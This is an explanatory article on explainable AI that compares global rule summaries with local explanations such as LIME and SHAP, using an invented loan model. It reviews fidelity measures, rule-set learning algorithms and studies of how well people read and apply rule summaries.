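# Global model summaries and local explanations: which helps users predict what an AI will do?

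## What do global summaries and local explanations tell a user, and how is the user's mental model tested?

Explainable AI is the study of methods that help people understand how an AI model arrives at its outputs. Many models, including neural networks, have far too many interacting parts for anyone to read directly. People who work with such a model still form expectations of it from experience, documentation or explanations. Psychologists call these expectations a mental model, meaning a person's beliefs about how a system works and what it will do. Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, describe it as a set of linked pieces of knowledge that lets a person mentally simulate the system and so predict, for example, how a classifier will label a new input.

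A global summary is meant to describe a model's behavior over its whole range of inputs, while a local explanation explains why the model gave one particular output. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed, as a hypothesis for others to test, that people need global explanations for scientific understanding or for detecting bias, and local ones to justify a single decision, such as a rejected loan. This hypothesis does not address which format makes a person better at predicting the model. Most experiments on that question date from before 2025 and used small classifiers or game-playing agents.

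### A loan model

An invented example makes the difference concrete. A model decides loan applications. It approves anyone who has an income of at least 40,000 and debt below 30% of income. It also approves anyone who has a guarantor, a person who promises to repay if the borrower does not. It refuses everyone else. One hundred people apply:

| Applicants | Number | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
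| Income of at least 40,000, debt below 30%, no guarantor | 50 | Approve |
| Income of at least 40,000, debt of 30% or more, no guarantor | 15 | Refuse |
| Income below 40,000, guarantor | 5 | Approve |
| Income below 40,000, no guarantor | 30 | Refuse |

Ana is one of the first 50. She earns 52,000, her debt is 20% and she has no guarantor. A local explanation of her result would be "The model approved Ana because her income is at least 40,000 and her debt is below 30%." A global summary would be "The model approves applicants with an income of at least 40,000 and debt below 30%, and applicants with a guarantor. It refuses all others." Two sentences can describe the loan model exactly because it is so simple, but they could only approximate a neural network.

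Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, fit both formats into one definition. Let $f$ be the model, $A$ a region of possible inputs, and $T$ a candidate from some class $\mathcal{T}$ of readable models, such as sets of rules. $L(T,f,A)$ measures how badly $T$ imitates $f$ on $A$. $\Omega(T)$ measures how complex $T$ is, for instance by its number of rules. Then $T$ is an explanation of $f$ on $A$ if

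$$L(T,f,A)\le \inf_{T'\in\mathcal{T}}L(T',f,A)+\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Omega(T)\le\kappa .$$

The error of $T$ must be within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the lowest error that the class allows, and its complexity must stay under a limit $\kappa$. For a global explanation, $A$ contains all the inputs that matter for the task. For a local explanation, $A$ is a neighborhood containing every input within some distance $r$ of the input in question.

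The error condition is relative, so the best readable model in the class qualifies as an explanation even if all of them imitate $f$ badly. A user therefore also needs to know the explanation's fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as $f$.

### Scores, rules and examples

The most common local explanation is a feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature pushed an output up or down. A large share of the experiments use the attribution methods LIME or SHAP.

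*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction without access to the model's internals. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance a text with random words removed, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original input and keeping only a few features so that a person can read the result. The linear model's weights are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME shows sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The linear model is a surrogate (a simple, readable model trained to imitate a complex one), but it imitates the complex model only near that one input.

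*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for sharing out credit. SHAP starts from the model's average output and adds the features one at a time, measuring how much each one changes the expected output. For Ana the starting point is 55%, the share of all applicants whom the model approves. The model approves 50 of the 65 applicants with sufficient income, or 77%, so her income adds 22 points. Her low debt then makes approval certain and adds another 23, and her lack of a guarantor changes nothing. These amounts depend on the order of the features. If the missing guarantor comes first, it subtracts about 2 points and income then adds 24. SHAP therefore averages over all possible orders. Its scores always add up to the difference between the average output and the output being explained, which for Ana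 is 45 points.

These numbers are less objective than they look. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as what to compare the input with and which neighborhood counts as local. If Ana is compared with the 15 applicants whom the model refused for their debt, instead of with the average applicant, her income gets no credit, because they have the income too. The survey also cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey also distinguish attribution from cause, since users generally can't tell from a score what would happen if a feature changed. For example, a user couldn't tell from Ana's 23 points for debt that 28% would still pass and 31% would not.

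A rule does reveal that, because it contains the threshold. Rules can be local or global. A local rule gives conditions under which the model will almost always repeat the output it gave for the input being explained, while a global set of rules is meant to cover every input.

Examples can also serve as either local explanations or global summaries. In *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) describe explanations that present similar inputs with the same or similar outputs, and warn that such examples can mislead when the training data are unevenly distributed. For a global view, Ribeiro and colleagues select several explained cases that together represent the model. Examples fit the formal definition above only loosely, because a handful of cases does not produce an output for a new applicant. The user has to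 work out the rule that connects them.

### What each format leaves to the user

To predict other cases from a local explanation, a user has to generalize it. Ana's explanation is correct and complete for her case. A loan officer who reads it can safely infer that the model will approve others with her income and debt. The officer may also wrongly infer that it refuses everyone else, because the explanation gives no reason to think about the five applicants with guarantors, whom the model also approves. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) makes a related point with its own loan example. Income may be enough to explain one applicant's result but still be a poor guide across all applicants if the outcome depends on how features combine. The guarantor is the clearest case in the invented model, since having one is enough to determine the output, but lacking one doesn't determine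 it for the other 95 applicants.

Users can generalize correctly from a local explanation when they have other knowledge to draw on. Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a text classifier (a support vector machine) that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The local explanation raised the suspicion of a problem, but a count over the whole dataset was needed to show its extent.

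A global summary, by contrast, requires the user to apply general rules to the case at hand. Suppose an applicant earns 38,000, has debt of 10% and has a guarantor. The officer must notice that the applicant's income fails the first rule, remember the second rule, and see that satisfying one rule is enough. This is easy with two rules but gets harder as the rules multiply or share conditions, and a user can go wrong even if the summary is perfect.

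The summary may also be wrong about this case. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, but that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. The second claim holds only if the global fidelity is perfect. A summary that left out the guarantor rule would agree with the model on most applicants but be wrong about all five who have a guarantor.

### Measuring what the user has learned

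Fidelity is a property of a summary, and researchers can compute it without asking anyone anything. Whether a person's expectations are accurate is a separate matter that needs human participants. Six measures recur in the experiments:

| Measure | What it would ask about the loan model |
|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Here is a new applicant. Will the model approve? |
| Counterfactual simulation | The model approved Ana. What would it do if her debt were 35%? |
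| Error prediction | Will the model be wrong about this applicant? |
| Decision accuracy | The model recommends approval. Should the bank lend? |
| Overreliance | How often does the officer accept a recommendation that is wrong? |
| Self-rated understanding | How well do you understand the model, from 1 to 7? |

The two simulation tests go back to Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person must say what would have to change for the model to give a desired output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) instead edited the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output, because open-ended answers are hard to collect in large numbers. Both counterfactual versions remain in use. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026),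 users change an attribute to obtain a different prediction, while *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the prediction version to explanations of language models.

People can score well on a forward simulation test without understanding the model. Many explanations reveal the model's prediction; a LIME explanation, for example, can include the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another. They also measured how well the same people predicted the model's output after seeing examples without explanations, and they balanced the test between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. Otherwise, if the model was usually right, participants who knew the subject could score well by ignoring the model and guessing the true answer.

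*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) showed people an explanation with each of 20 test cases and withheld only the AI's decision. This design tests whether people can read an explanation, but not whether they can apply what they learned to a case without one, which is harder and is what users of local explanations need to do.

Schrills and Franke point out that the number of correct predictions does not show which of a user's beliefs is wrong. For example, one officer may not know of the guarantor rule, and another may know it but think it also requires low debt. Both will wrongly predict a refusal for a low-income applicant with a guarantor and heavy debts, but they need different corrections. Schrills and Franke propose asking participants to assemble the rules they think the system follows. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, recommend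 combining prediction tasks with interviews.

Predicting a model's output is different from predicting its errors. An officer who knows both loan rules will predict every output correctly. If one guarantor has just gone bankrupt, the officer will still be right to predict "approve", but only someone who knows about the bankruptcy can tell that the approval is a mistake. Another officer may have noticed that the model does badly with seasonal workers without being able to name a single rule. An error is a mismatch between the output and the truth, so a person needs to know both to spot one. Mohseni and colleagues accordingly list output prediction and failure prediction as separate measures.

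In decision tasks the user sees the model's output and has to decide what to do with it, not predict it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that check whether a person and an AI together decide more accurately than the person alone. Accuracy can improve just because the person accepts whatever the model outputs. If a model is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the user accepts every output, decision accuracy is 90%, but the user has also accepted all ten errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) objects on these grounds to treating compliance with an accurate system as appropriate reliance.

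Those ten cases are examples of overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Some definitions are stricter. The one in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which a user first decided correctly, then saw wrong advice and switched. When the user's first decision already matched the advice, the researchers cannot tell whether the advice had any influence.

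Self-rated understanding is the easiest measure to collect, but it is the weakest evidence of an accurate mental model. Hase and Bansal, for example, did not find that people's ratings of explanations predicted how much the explanations helped them. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports a similar gap for counterfactual explanations that give a single altered input ("with an income of 41,000 you would have been approved"): users consistently favor them in ratings, but several studies found no objective gain in understanding. This gap arises because people rate their understanding using the same mental model that the rating is supposed to check, so they don't notice when the model lacks a rule. An officer who has read only Ana's explanation could sincerely rate their understanding 6 out of 7 and then predict a refusal for all five applicants with guarantors.

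## How is a rule summary of a whole model made, and what does brevity cost?

A developer can produce a set of rules for a whole model in two ways. One is to build the model out of rules, so that the computer applies exactly what the user reads. The other is to keep a complex model and fit rules to its outputs, in which case the rules are a surrogate. If the model itself is made of rules, using fewer of them may make it perform worse, but the user still reads an exact description of it. Shortening a surrogate doesn't affect the model's performance, but it makes the description less faithful.

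The invented loan model is itself a set of rules. *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for learning such classifiers from data, in which the user can specify a preferred size and shape beforehand. Surrogates came later in this line of work and reuse most of the methods developed for such models.

### Learning a model that people can read

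In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) proposed an algorithm that learns a decision set, an unordered collection of if-then rules that a person can read one at a time. The main alternative is a rule list, an if-then-else chain in which a rule applies only if no earlier rule does. If the third rule of a list is "else if the patient is over 60 and overweight, then diabetes", a reader must also check that neither of the first two rules applies to the patient.

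The algorithm first uses Apriori, a standard method for finding frequent patterns in data, to list every combination of conditions (such as "smoker and aged at least 60") that holds for at least 1% of the cases. It then forms candidate rules by pairing each combination with each possible class, here a disease.

Next, the algorithm needs a score for any set of rules $R$ that it might pick from these candidates. Let $N$ be the number of cases, $M$ the number of combinations that Apriori found, and $L$ the number of conditions in the longest one. The score has seven terms:

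| Term | What it rewards | How it is computed |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | Few rules | $M$ minus the number of rules |
| $f_2$ | Short rules | $LM$ minus the total number of conditions |
| $f_3$ | Little overlap between rules for the same class | $NM^2$ minus the cases that two such rules share, summed over pairs |
| $f_4$ | Little overlap between rules for different classes | The same, for pairs with different classes |
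| $f_5$ | A rule for every class | Number of classes with at least one rule |
| $f_6$ | Precision | $NM$ minus the cases that each rule covers but labels wrongly, summed over rules |
| $f_7$ | Recall | Number of cases that at least one rule labels correctly |

The algorithm then looks for the set with the highest weighted sum,

$$\max_{R}\ \sum_{i=1}^{7}\lambda_i f_i(R),$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ determine how much each term counts. The large constants in the table only keep the terms from going negative.

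Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. An approximate search is possible because the score is submodular, meaning that a rule never adds more to a set than it would add to a smaller set contained in it. In the loan data, for example, the rule "approve if income is at least 40,000 and debt is below 30%" correctly labels 50 applicants, so it adds 50 to the recall term when the set is empty. It adds nothing to that term when the set already contains "approve if income is at least 40,000", because that rule labels the same 50 correctly.

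The search method, called smooth local search, keeps a working set of rules. It estimates by repeated sampling how much each candidate would raise or lower the score, and adds or drops rules until no change helps noticeably. It is guaranteed to reach, in expectation, about two fifths of the best possible score. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an empty set of rules gets the maximum score on five of the seven terms, and the large constants in those terms would put it above the two-fifths mark if all the weights were equal. The algorithm should therefore be judged by its results.

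When no rule applies to a case, the model outputs the most common class in the training data, and when several rules apply, it follows the one that did best in training. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec report that one of these fallbacks decided between 14% and 22% of cases, depending on the dataset. A user who has read only the rules therefore has an incomplete description of the model, even when the model itself consists of rules.

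### The price in accuracy

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec tested their algorithm on records of about 150,000 patients, each with one of six diseases. They measured accuracy by AUC, which reflects how well a model ranks patients who have a disease above patients who don't (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). They chose the weights to maximize AUC on held-out data, subject to limits that included at most 15 rules. Then they removed parts of the score to see what each contributed:

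| Version | AUC | Rules | Conditions per rule | Overlap | Diseases with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 61.19 | 12 | 3.17 | 0.09 | 6 of 6 |
| Without conciseness ($f_1$, $f_2$) | 63.64 | 14 | 6.88 | 0.04 | 6 of 6 |
| Without overlap ($f_3$, $f_4$) | 61.02 | 11 | 3.54 | 0.16 | 6 of 6 |
| Without class coverage ($f_5$) | 59.28 | 10 | 3.09 | 0.01 | 5 of 6 |
| Without precision ($f_6$) | 51.26 | 12 | 3.19 | 0.09 | 6 of 6 |
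| Without recall ($f_7$) | 53.38 | 11 | 3.18 | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |

Removing the conciseness terms raised AUC by 2.45 points but increased the total number of conditions from about 38 to about 96, leaving users with two and a half times as much to read. No method did well on these data. The best, an older rule learner called CN2, reached an AUC of 64.78 with 38 rules of almost ten conditions each. The short decision set's advantage over chance was about a quarter smaller than CN2's. On the paper's other two datasets, which concern bail outcomes and school graduation, its advantage was only 7% to 8% smaller than the best method's.

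Longer rules also overlapped less, presumably because a rule with seven conditions applies to fewer cases than one with three. Short rules therefore leave users with more ties to resolve, which offsets some of the reading they save.

The loss from brevity also varied by disease. Without the class-coverage term, the algorithm produced no rule for myelofibrosis, a rare blood cancer. A competing method that learns short rule lists produced no rule for either of the two rare blood cancers in the data. Rules for rare diseases improve overall accuracy very little, so an algorithm scored only on brevity and accuracy will tend to drop them.

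This ablation covers one dataset and gives no margins of error. *Interpretable Decision Sets* describes learning from hundreds of thousands of cases in a few minutes, but in an independent test reported in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018), the code took impractically long once Apriori had found more than 1,000 candidates. The algorithm's accuracy was also not competitive with that of other rule-set algorithms on most of 15 datasets, even with the conciseness weights that did best on the test data. Some of the shortfall in accuracy may therefore come from this algorithm and not from brevity.

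Later methods have the same aim but search for rules differently. *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) limits the number of rules and looks for rules that differ from one another as much as possible. The resulting set is guaranteed to score at least half the best possible score. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues, 2021) looks for the smallest possible decision set by first listing individual rules and then choosing among them.

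### Fitting rules to a black box

To summarize an existing model, a developer can run cases through it and fit rules to its outputs instead of the true labels. The rules' accuracy then measures how often they agree with the model. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues did this with an algorithm called BETA in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017), and developed it into MUSE in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (2019).

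MUSE arranges its rules on two levels. The outer level defines a region of the input space, such as "men under 50", and the inner level gives the rules that apply there, such as "if the patient has had depression before but has no insomnia or melancholy, the model outputs 'healthy'". The five terms of the score reward using few conditions, keeping the features that define regions separate from those in the inner rules, avoiding overlap, covering many cases and agreeing with the black box. Hard limits cap the size of the summary, and in the experiments these were 20 rules, five regions and seven conditions in any one region description or inner rule. MUSE again uses local search, which is guaranteed to find a summary with at least about one fifth of the best possible score.

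The agreement term counts only the cases that some rule covers. Suppose a summary of the loan model has one rule, "approve if income is at least 40,000 and debt is below 30%", which is never wrong about the 50 applicants it covers. MUSE would assign the other 50 the model's most common output among them, which is "refuse". That is correct for 45 of them, so the summary's fidelity is 95% even though its coverage (the share of cases to which at least one rule applies) is only 50%. The agreement term doesn't count any of the five errors, because they are all among the applicants the rule doesn't cover.

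The main experiment summarized a five-layer neural network that predicted depression from the records of about 33,000 people. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues plotted fidelity against summary size for MUSE, ordinary decision sets, rule lists and a variant of LIME that uses rules. MUSE and ordinary decision sets had the best trade-off when size was measured by the number of rules. MUSE was clearly ahead when size was measured by the average number of conditions per rule, reaching about 80% fidelity with ten conditions, while the others needed at least 20. This average overstates the length of MUSE's printed summary because it counts a region's conditions again for every rule inside that region.

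The exact level is uncertain. The 2017 paper describes what appears to be the same comparison and gives about 85% for BETA at ten conditions per rule. It also reports about 85% with five regions, whereas LIME needed about 20 local models. Both figures need to be compared with a baseline. The network had two possible outputs, so always predicting the more common one would match it at least half the time. For the loan model, the rule "approve everyone" has a fidelity of 55%.

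At 80% fidelity, the summary gives a different output from the network for one patient in five. That is a high error rate for a description that a doctor might use to predict the network's output. Both papers also report that people answered questions about the rules accurately, but a doctor could answer every such question correctly and still be wrong about the network for the patients where the two disagree.

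MUSE can also build the summary around features the user chooses. If a doctor wants to know how exercise and smoking matter, MUSE uses only those features to define the regions. In 100 runs with randomly chosen features, its summaries had 22% fewer rules than decision sets fitted separately in each region, and 38% fewer than rule lists, at the same fidelity.

### Who is in the cases that a short summary gets wrong?

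Three summaries of the loan model show how fidelity rises with length. Each refuses everyone it doesn't approve:

| Summary | Agrees with the model on | Applicants it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if income is at least 40,000 | 80 of 100 | 15 with high debt, 5 with a guarantor |
| Approve if income is at least 40,000 and debt is below 30% | 95 of 100 | 5 with a guarantor |
| The same, and also approve anyone with a guarantor | 100 of 100 | None |

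The debt condition corrects 15 cases and the guarantor rule only five, so an algorithm that has to shorten the summary will drop the guarantor rule first. Suppose it scores each summary by the number of applicants the summary gets right, minus a fixed penalty per condition. With a penalty of 4, the three summaries score 76, 87 and 88, so the algorithm chooses the complete one. With a penalty of 6, they score 74, 83 and 82, so it chooses the one without the guarantor rule.

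The resulting summary has a fidelity of 95% overall, but 0% for applicants with a guarantor and 100% for everyone else. The model applies a simple, consistent rule to applicants with a guarantor, and the summary omits that rule only because the group is small. If the group were smaller, say one applicant in 200, the rule would not be a candidate for the summary at all, because Apriori discards combinations that hold for less than 1% of cases.

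Choosing between summaries of equal fidelity can also shift errors from one group to another. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) compares two rule sets on COMPAS, a dataset used for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They had similar accuracy but very different statistical parity on race, which measures how similar the rates of a given prediction are across racial groups. Those rule sets were models and not surrogates, but an overall fidelity score does not show such differences either.

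MUSE's customization is a partial remedy. An officer who asked for regions defined by whether an applicant has a guarantor would see the missing rule, but the officer would have to suspect already that guarantors matter. Reporting fidelity separately for each group has the same limitation, since someone has to choose the groups. Fidelity also measures only how often the rules' outputs match the model's, so even a score of 100% would not prove that the model reaches its outputs for the reasons given in the rules.

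### Choosing a few features instead of rules

A still shorter summary names only the features that matter most. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* asks which set $K$ of at most $k$ features best fixes a model's output across all inputs. Draw one applicant $x$ at random, then draw another applicant $z$ from those who match $x$ on every feature in $K$. The relevance of $K$ is the probability that the model $f$ treats the two alike:

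$$\text{relevance}(K)=\Pr\left[f(x)=f(z)\mid z_K=x_K\right].$$

For the 100 loan applicants, relevance is 50.5% when $K$ is empty and 68% when $K$ contains only whether income reaches 40,000. Adding whether debt is below 30% raises it to about 91%, assuming debt is unrelated to having a guarantor among low-income applicants. Adding whether the applicant has a guarantor raises it to 100%.

These figures are lower than the fidelities of 80% and 95% above because relevance is a stricter measure. If the model gives the less common output to a share $m$ of a group, a rule that predicts the more common output is wrong for that share. Two random members of the group get different outputs with probability $2m(1-m)$, which is between $m$ and $2m$. The error in relevance is therefore one to two times the error of the best rules using the same features.

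The researchers tested their method on small neural networks trained on nine tabular datasets, after turning every feature into a yes/no test. Five of the nine show the range of results:

| Dataset | Features | Error with 3 features | Error with 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 16 | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Adult (income) | 11 | 12.4% | 7.6% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 13 | 13.8% | 11.0% |
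| German credit | 20 | 24.7% | 21.7% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 32.6% | 24.9% |

Some models evidently allow a much shorter summary than others. The credit network is hard to summarize briefly. Its best three features are the status of the checking account, the length of the loan and the amount of savings. By the relation above, even the best rules using only those features would be wrong about the network in 12% to 25% of cases, and adding two more features hardly helps. The error for bank marketing is low partly because the labels in that dataset are so unbalanced that even rules using no features would do well.

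A list of features also leaves more for the user to work out than rules do. A loan officer can learn from it that savings matter, but not which combinations of features lead to approval, and just three yes/no features divide the applicants into eight groups. Here too, the average may not reflect a small group. When the chosen features are income and debt, the model's output for an applicant with a guarantor matches its output for a random low-income applicant only 14% of the time.

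Such global feature sets are in one respect easier to compute than local ones. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove that, for a fixed dataset and any model that runs efficiently, an efficient algorithm can find a global set from which no feature can be dropped without relevance falling below a chosen level. The algorithm starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one that matters least. The same task is NP-hard for a single prediction by a neural network or a tree ensemble.

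An extra feature never lowers relevance on average, but it can lower it for one person. For example, a model refuses an applicant because of high debt. It refuses 45% of all applicants but only 23% of those with sufficient income, so holding this applicant's income fixed makes the refusal look less likely. Holding the debt fixed as well makes it certain. An algorithm that removes features one at a time therefore can't stop too early in the global case, but it can in the local case, because removing two features together might work where removing either alone does not.

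A set of features from which none can be dropped need not be the smallest one, and a model can have very many such sets. Bassan and colleagues prove only that the smallest global set can be approximated, and their proof assumes that features are independent of each other. Under that assumption, a feature contributes at least as much to a large set as to a small one. A greedy search that adds the single best feature at each step can then overlook features that are useful only together.

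*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* demonstrates this with an artificial model in which one feature helps a little by itself and several others help only in combination. In 28 of 30 runs with three or more features allowed, greedy search chose the feature that helps by itself and ended with an error of 25%. The paper's algorithm, which estimates how strongly groups of features jointly affect the output, found the perfect set every time. On the nine real datasets, it found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and greedy search in 211, but greedy search's error was never more than 1.8 percentage points above the best. Greedy search also finished in a fraction of a second, while the paper's algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes to choose five features.

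The algorithm's running time grows only moderately with the number of features in the data but steeply with the number allowed in the summary. For yes/no features, each additional one allowed in the summary roughly quadruples the number of times the algorithm must query the model. The algorithm draws cases as if features were independent. For real loan applicants, whose income, debt and savings are related, it would measure relevance partly on combinations that rarely or never occur.

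## How well can people read and apply rule summaries?

A rule summary only helps people who read it correctly. Most experiments on how well people read rules show them a set of rules, ask questions that the rules answer, and count a response as correct if it follows from the rules. In these experiments, the way the rules connected affected accuracy, while the number of rules mainly affected how long people took to answer.

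### Separate rules and chained rules

In 2016, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their decision sets on 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford, who already knew how if-then-else statements work. Each student saw either a decision set or a rule list, both learned from the records of patients with six diseases. The students answered ten true-false questions about whether a few facts about a hypothetical patient were enough to be certain of a disease. Suppose a rule assigns lung cancer to smokers aged 50 or over who have a respiratory illness. Knowing only that a patient smokes and has the illness is not enough, because the patient may be younger than 50. For two further questions, students described in plain language all the patients to whom the rules assign a given disease. Two evaluators marked each description, and the researchers dropped the roughly one in ten on which they disagreed.

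| Measure | Decision set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| True-false answers that were correct | 97% | 82% |
| Seconds per true-false question | 28 | 36 |
| Descriptions that were correct | 81% | 17% |
| Seconds per correct description | 113 | 397 |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

The standard errors are 6 points for the descriptions and at most 2 for the true-false answers, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The last two rows are less certain because only about eight correct descriptions came from the rule list, assuming half the students saw each format.

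The loan model, rewritten as a rule list, shows why lists are hard to describe:

1. If the applicant has a guarantor, approve.
2. Else, if income is below 40,000, refuse.
3. Else, if debt is 30% of income or more, refuse.
4. Else, approve.

Line 3 refuses only people with high debt, an income of at least 40,000 and no guarantor, although it mentions only debt, because each line applies only when none of the earlier lines do. To describe who gets refused, a loan officer has to combine lines 2 and 3 and add "no guarantor" to both. Lines with several conditions are harder to negate. A patient can fail to meet the lung cancer rule by not smoking, by having no respiratory illness or by being under 50, and a full description of any later rule has to allow for all three.

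The students' mistakes fit this account. With both formats, they often described only one of several rules for a disease. With the list, they also forgot the negations or described one disease in terms of another, writing, for instance, that a patient without lung cancer probably has depression.

The list was probably shorter than the decision set. Lakkaraju and colleagues measure a list rule by its own conditions plus those of every earlier rule, and the 11 rules of the list learned from these data averaged 8.46 conditions by that measure. If the rules were about equally long, each had only about 1.4 conditions of its own, for a total of about 16, compared with about 38 in the decision set. The students thus seem to have done worse with the list even though it had less than half as many conditions to read.

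But both kinds of question favor separate rules. Someone predicting the output for one fully described patient can go down a decision list and stop at the first rule that fits, without working out any negations. With a decision set, they have to check every rule, because rules for two diseases may both apply, and then a tie-break that isn't in the rules decides the output. The 2016 study did not include this forward simulation task, so it doesn't establish which format is better for it.

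A reader who predicts the output correctly may still misidentify the reasons for it. Ana, for example, reaches line 4 of the loan list. An officer who retraces her path might conclude that the model approved her because she has no guarantor, a sufficient income and low debt. But the missing guarantor is not a reason, because line 1 would have approved her if she had one. *No silver bullet* (2023) argues that this is a general problem with models that people are supposed to understand by reading them. People can learn a procedure for finding correct reasons by inspection, but those reasons may include any number of unnecessary conditions. The paper recommends having a computer find the reasons, which is fast for decision trees and rule lists.

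In 2019, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared the formats again as summaries of a neural network that predicts depression. They randomly gave each of 33 people a two-level MUSE summary, an ordinary decision set or a rule list. Each person answered five questions, such as whether the summary makes it certain that a 65-year-old woman is healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true of her. People with MUSE answered 94.5% of questions correctly and took an average of 160 seconds per question, compared with 89.2% and 231 seconds for the decision set and 83.7% and 369 seconds for the rule list.

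Decision sets again did better than lists, but by 5.5 percentage points instead of 15. The groups also differed by only a few answers. With 11 people in each group, the three percentages correspond to about 52, 49 and 46 correct answers out of 55. The paper gives no margins of error. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2016 study, so this was not an independent replication.

Another 11 people answered the same five questions, each with a MUSE summary customized to the features in that question. They answered 98.3% correctly, or all but about one of 55, and took 78 seconds per question, half as long as people took with the standard MUSE summary. However, the researchers had chosen the relevant features for them, which users would normally have to do themselves.

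Lakkaraju and colleagues also planned to test MUSE against LIME. They dropped the comparison when people in preliminary discussions found such questions almost impossible to answer from LIME's local explanations, which don't specify the cases they apply to. Instead, they showed 12 people both formats, and all 12 said they preferred MUSE for these questions. Their preference concerned questions that suit a global summary, so it is weak evidence about which format would help people predict what the network will do.

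### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied size separately from format. They handwrote decision sets about which foods various aliens like and which medicines suit them. Participants could not answer from prior knowledge, and each question concerned a new alien, so learning about one did not help with the next. With the rules in front of them, participants chose a food or medicine that fit the rules (forward simulation), checked whether a given recommendation fit, and judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation fit (counterfactual simulation).

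The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, 150 for each of six experiments, but analyzed the answers of only 367. Nearly all the others had failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already do the tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have raised the accuracy figures.

The table gives the estimated effect of each change on the time people took to reach a correct answer:

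| Change to the rules | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| One more term in the output of each line | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| One more defined concept | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
| Concepts written out in place instead of named separately | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |

The effects of concepts were statistically significant in both domains, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. For the first two rows, the paper's text reports significant effects only for recipes, but its results table shows them only for medicines. In three other places, the text also reports results for one domain that the tables show for the other, so the domain labels were probably swapped in either the text or the tables. It's unclear from the paper which is correct, but the estimates for the two domains are close enough that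 the mix-up hardly matters in practice.

A defined concept is a name for a combination of conditions. In an example from *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), "windy" means that the alien is checking the news or coughing. That paper is an earlier version of the study and covered only the checking task. In the loan model, "creditworthy" could be defined as having an income of at least 40,000 and debt below 30%, and the rule would then be "approve creditworthy applicants". People were faster when the conditions were written in the rule itself, perhaps because with a name they have to look in two places. The researchers had expected names to save time. However, each name applied to only one alien. An officer who used "creditworthy" every day would soon stop looking it up, and Lage and colleagues leave open how much familiarity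 matters.

People needed every concept to reach the answer in this experiment, but they could skip any line that didn't fit the alien in question. The result therefore also doesn't show that a concept is inherently six times as demanding as a line.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The instructions prioritized accuracy over speed, so people presumably took longer instead of making more mistakes. In pilot studies, asking people to hurry made them much less accurate. A loan officer with a queue of applicants might therefore make mistakes where these participants only took a few seconds longer. The longest decision sets had ten lines plus any definitions, so the result also can't be extended to summaries of 20 or more rules.

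The kind of task made a bigger difference. In the experiments on length, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer than forward simulation questions, and the odds of a correct answer were four to five times lower. A person who can predict what the model will do with Ana may still struggle to predict what it would do if her debt rose, even when they can see every rule.

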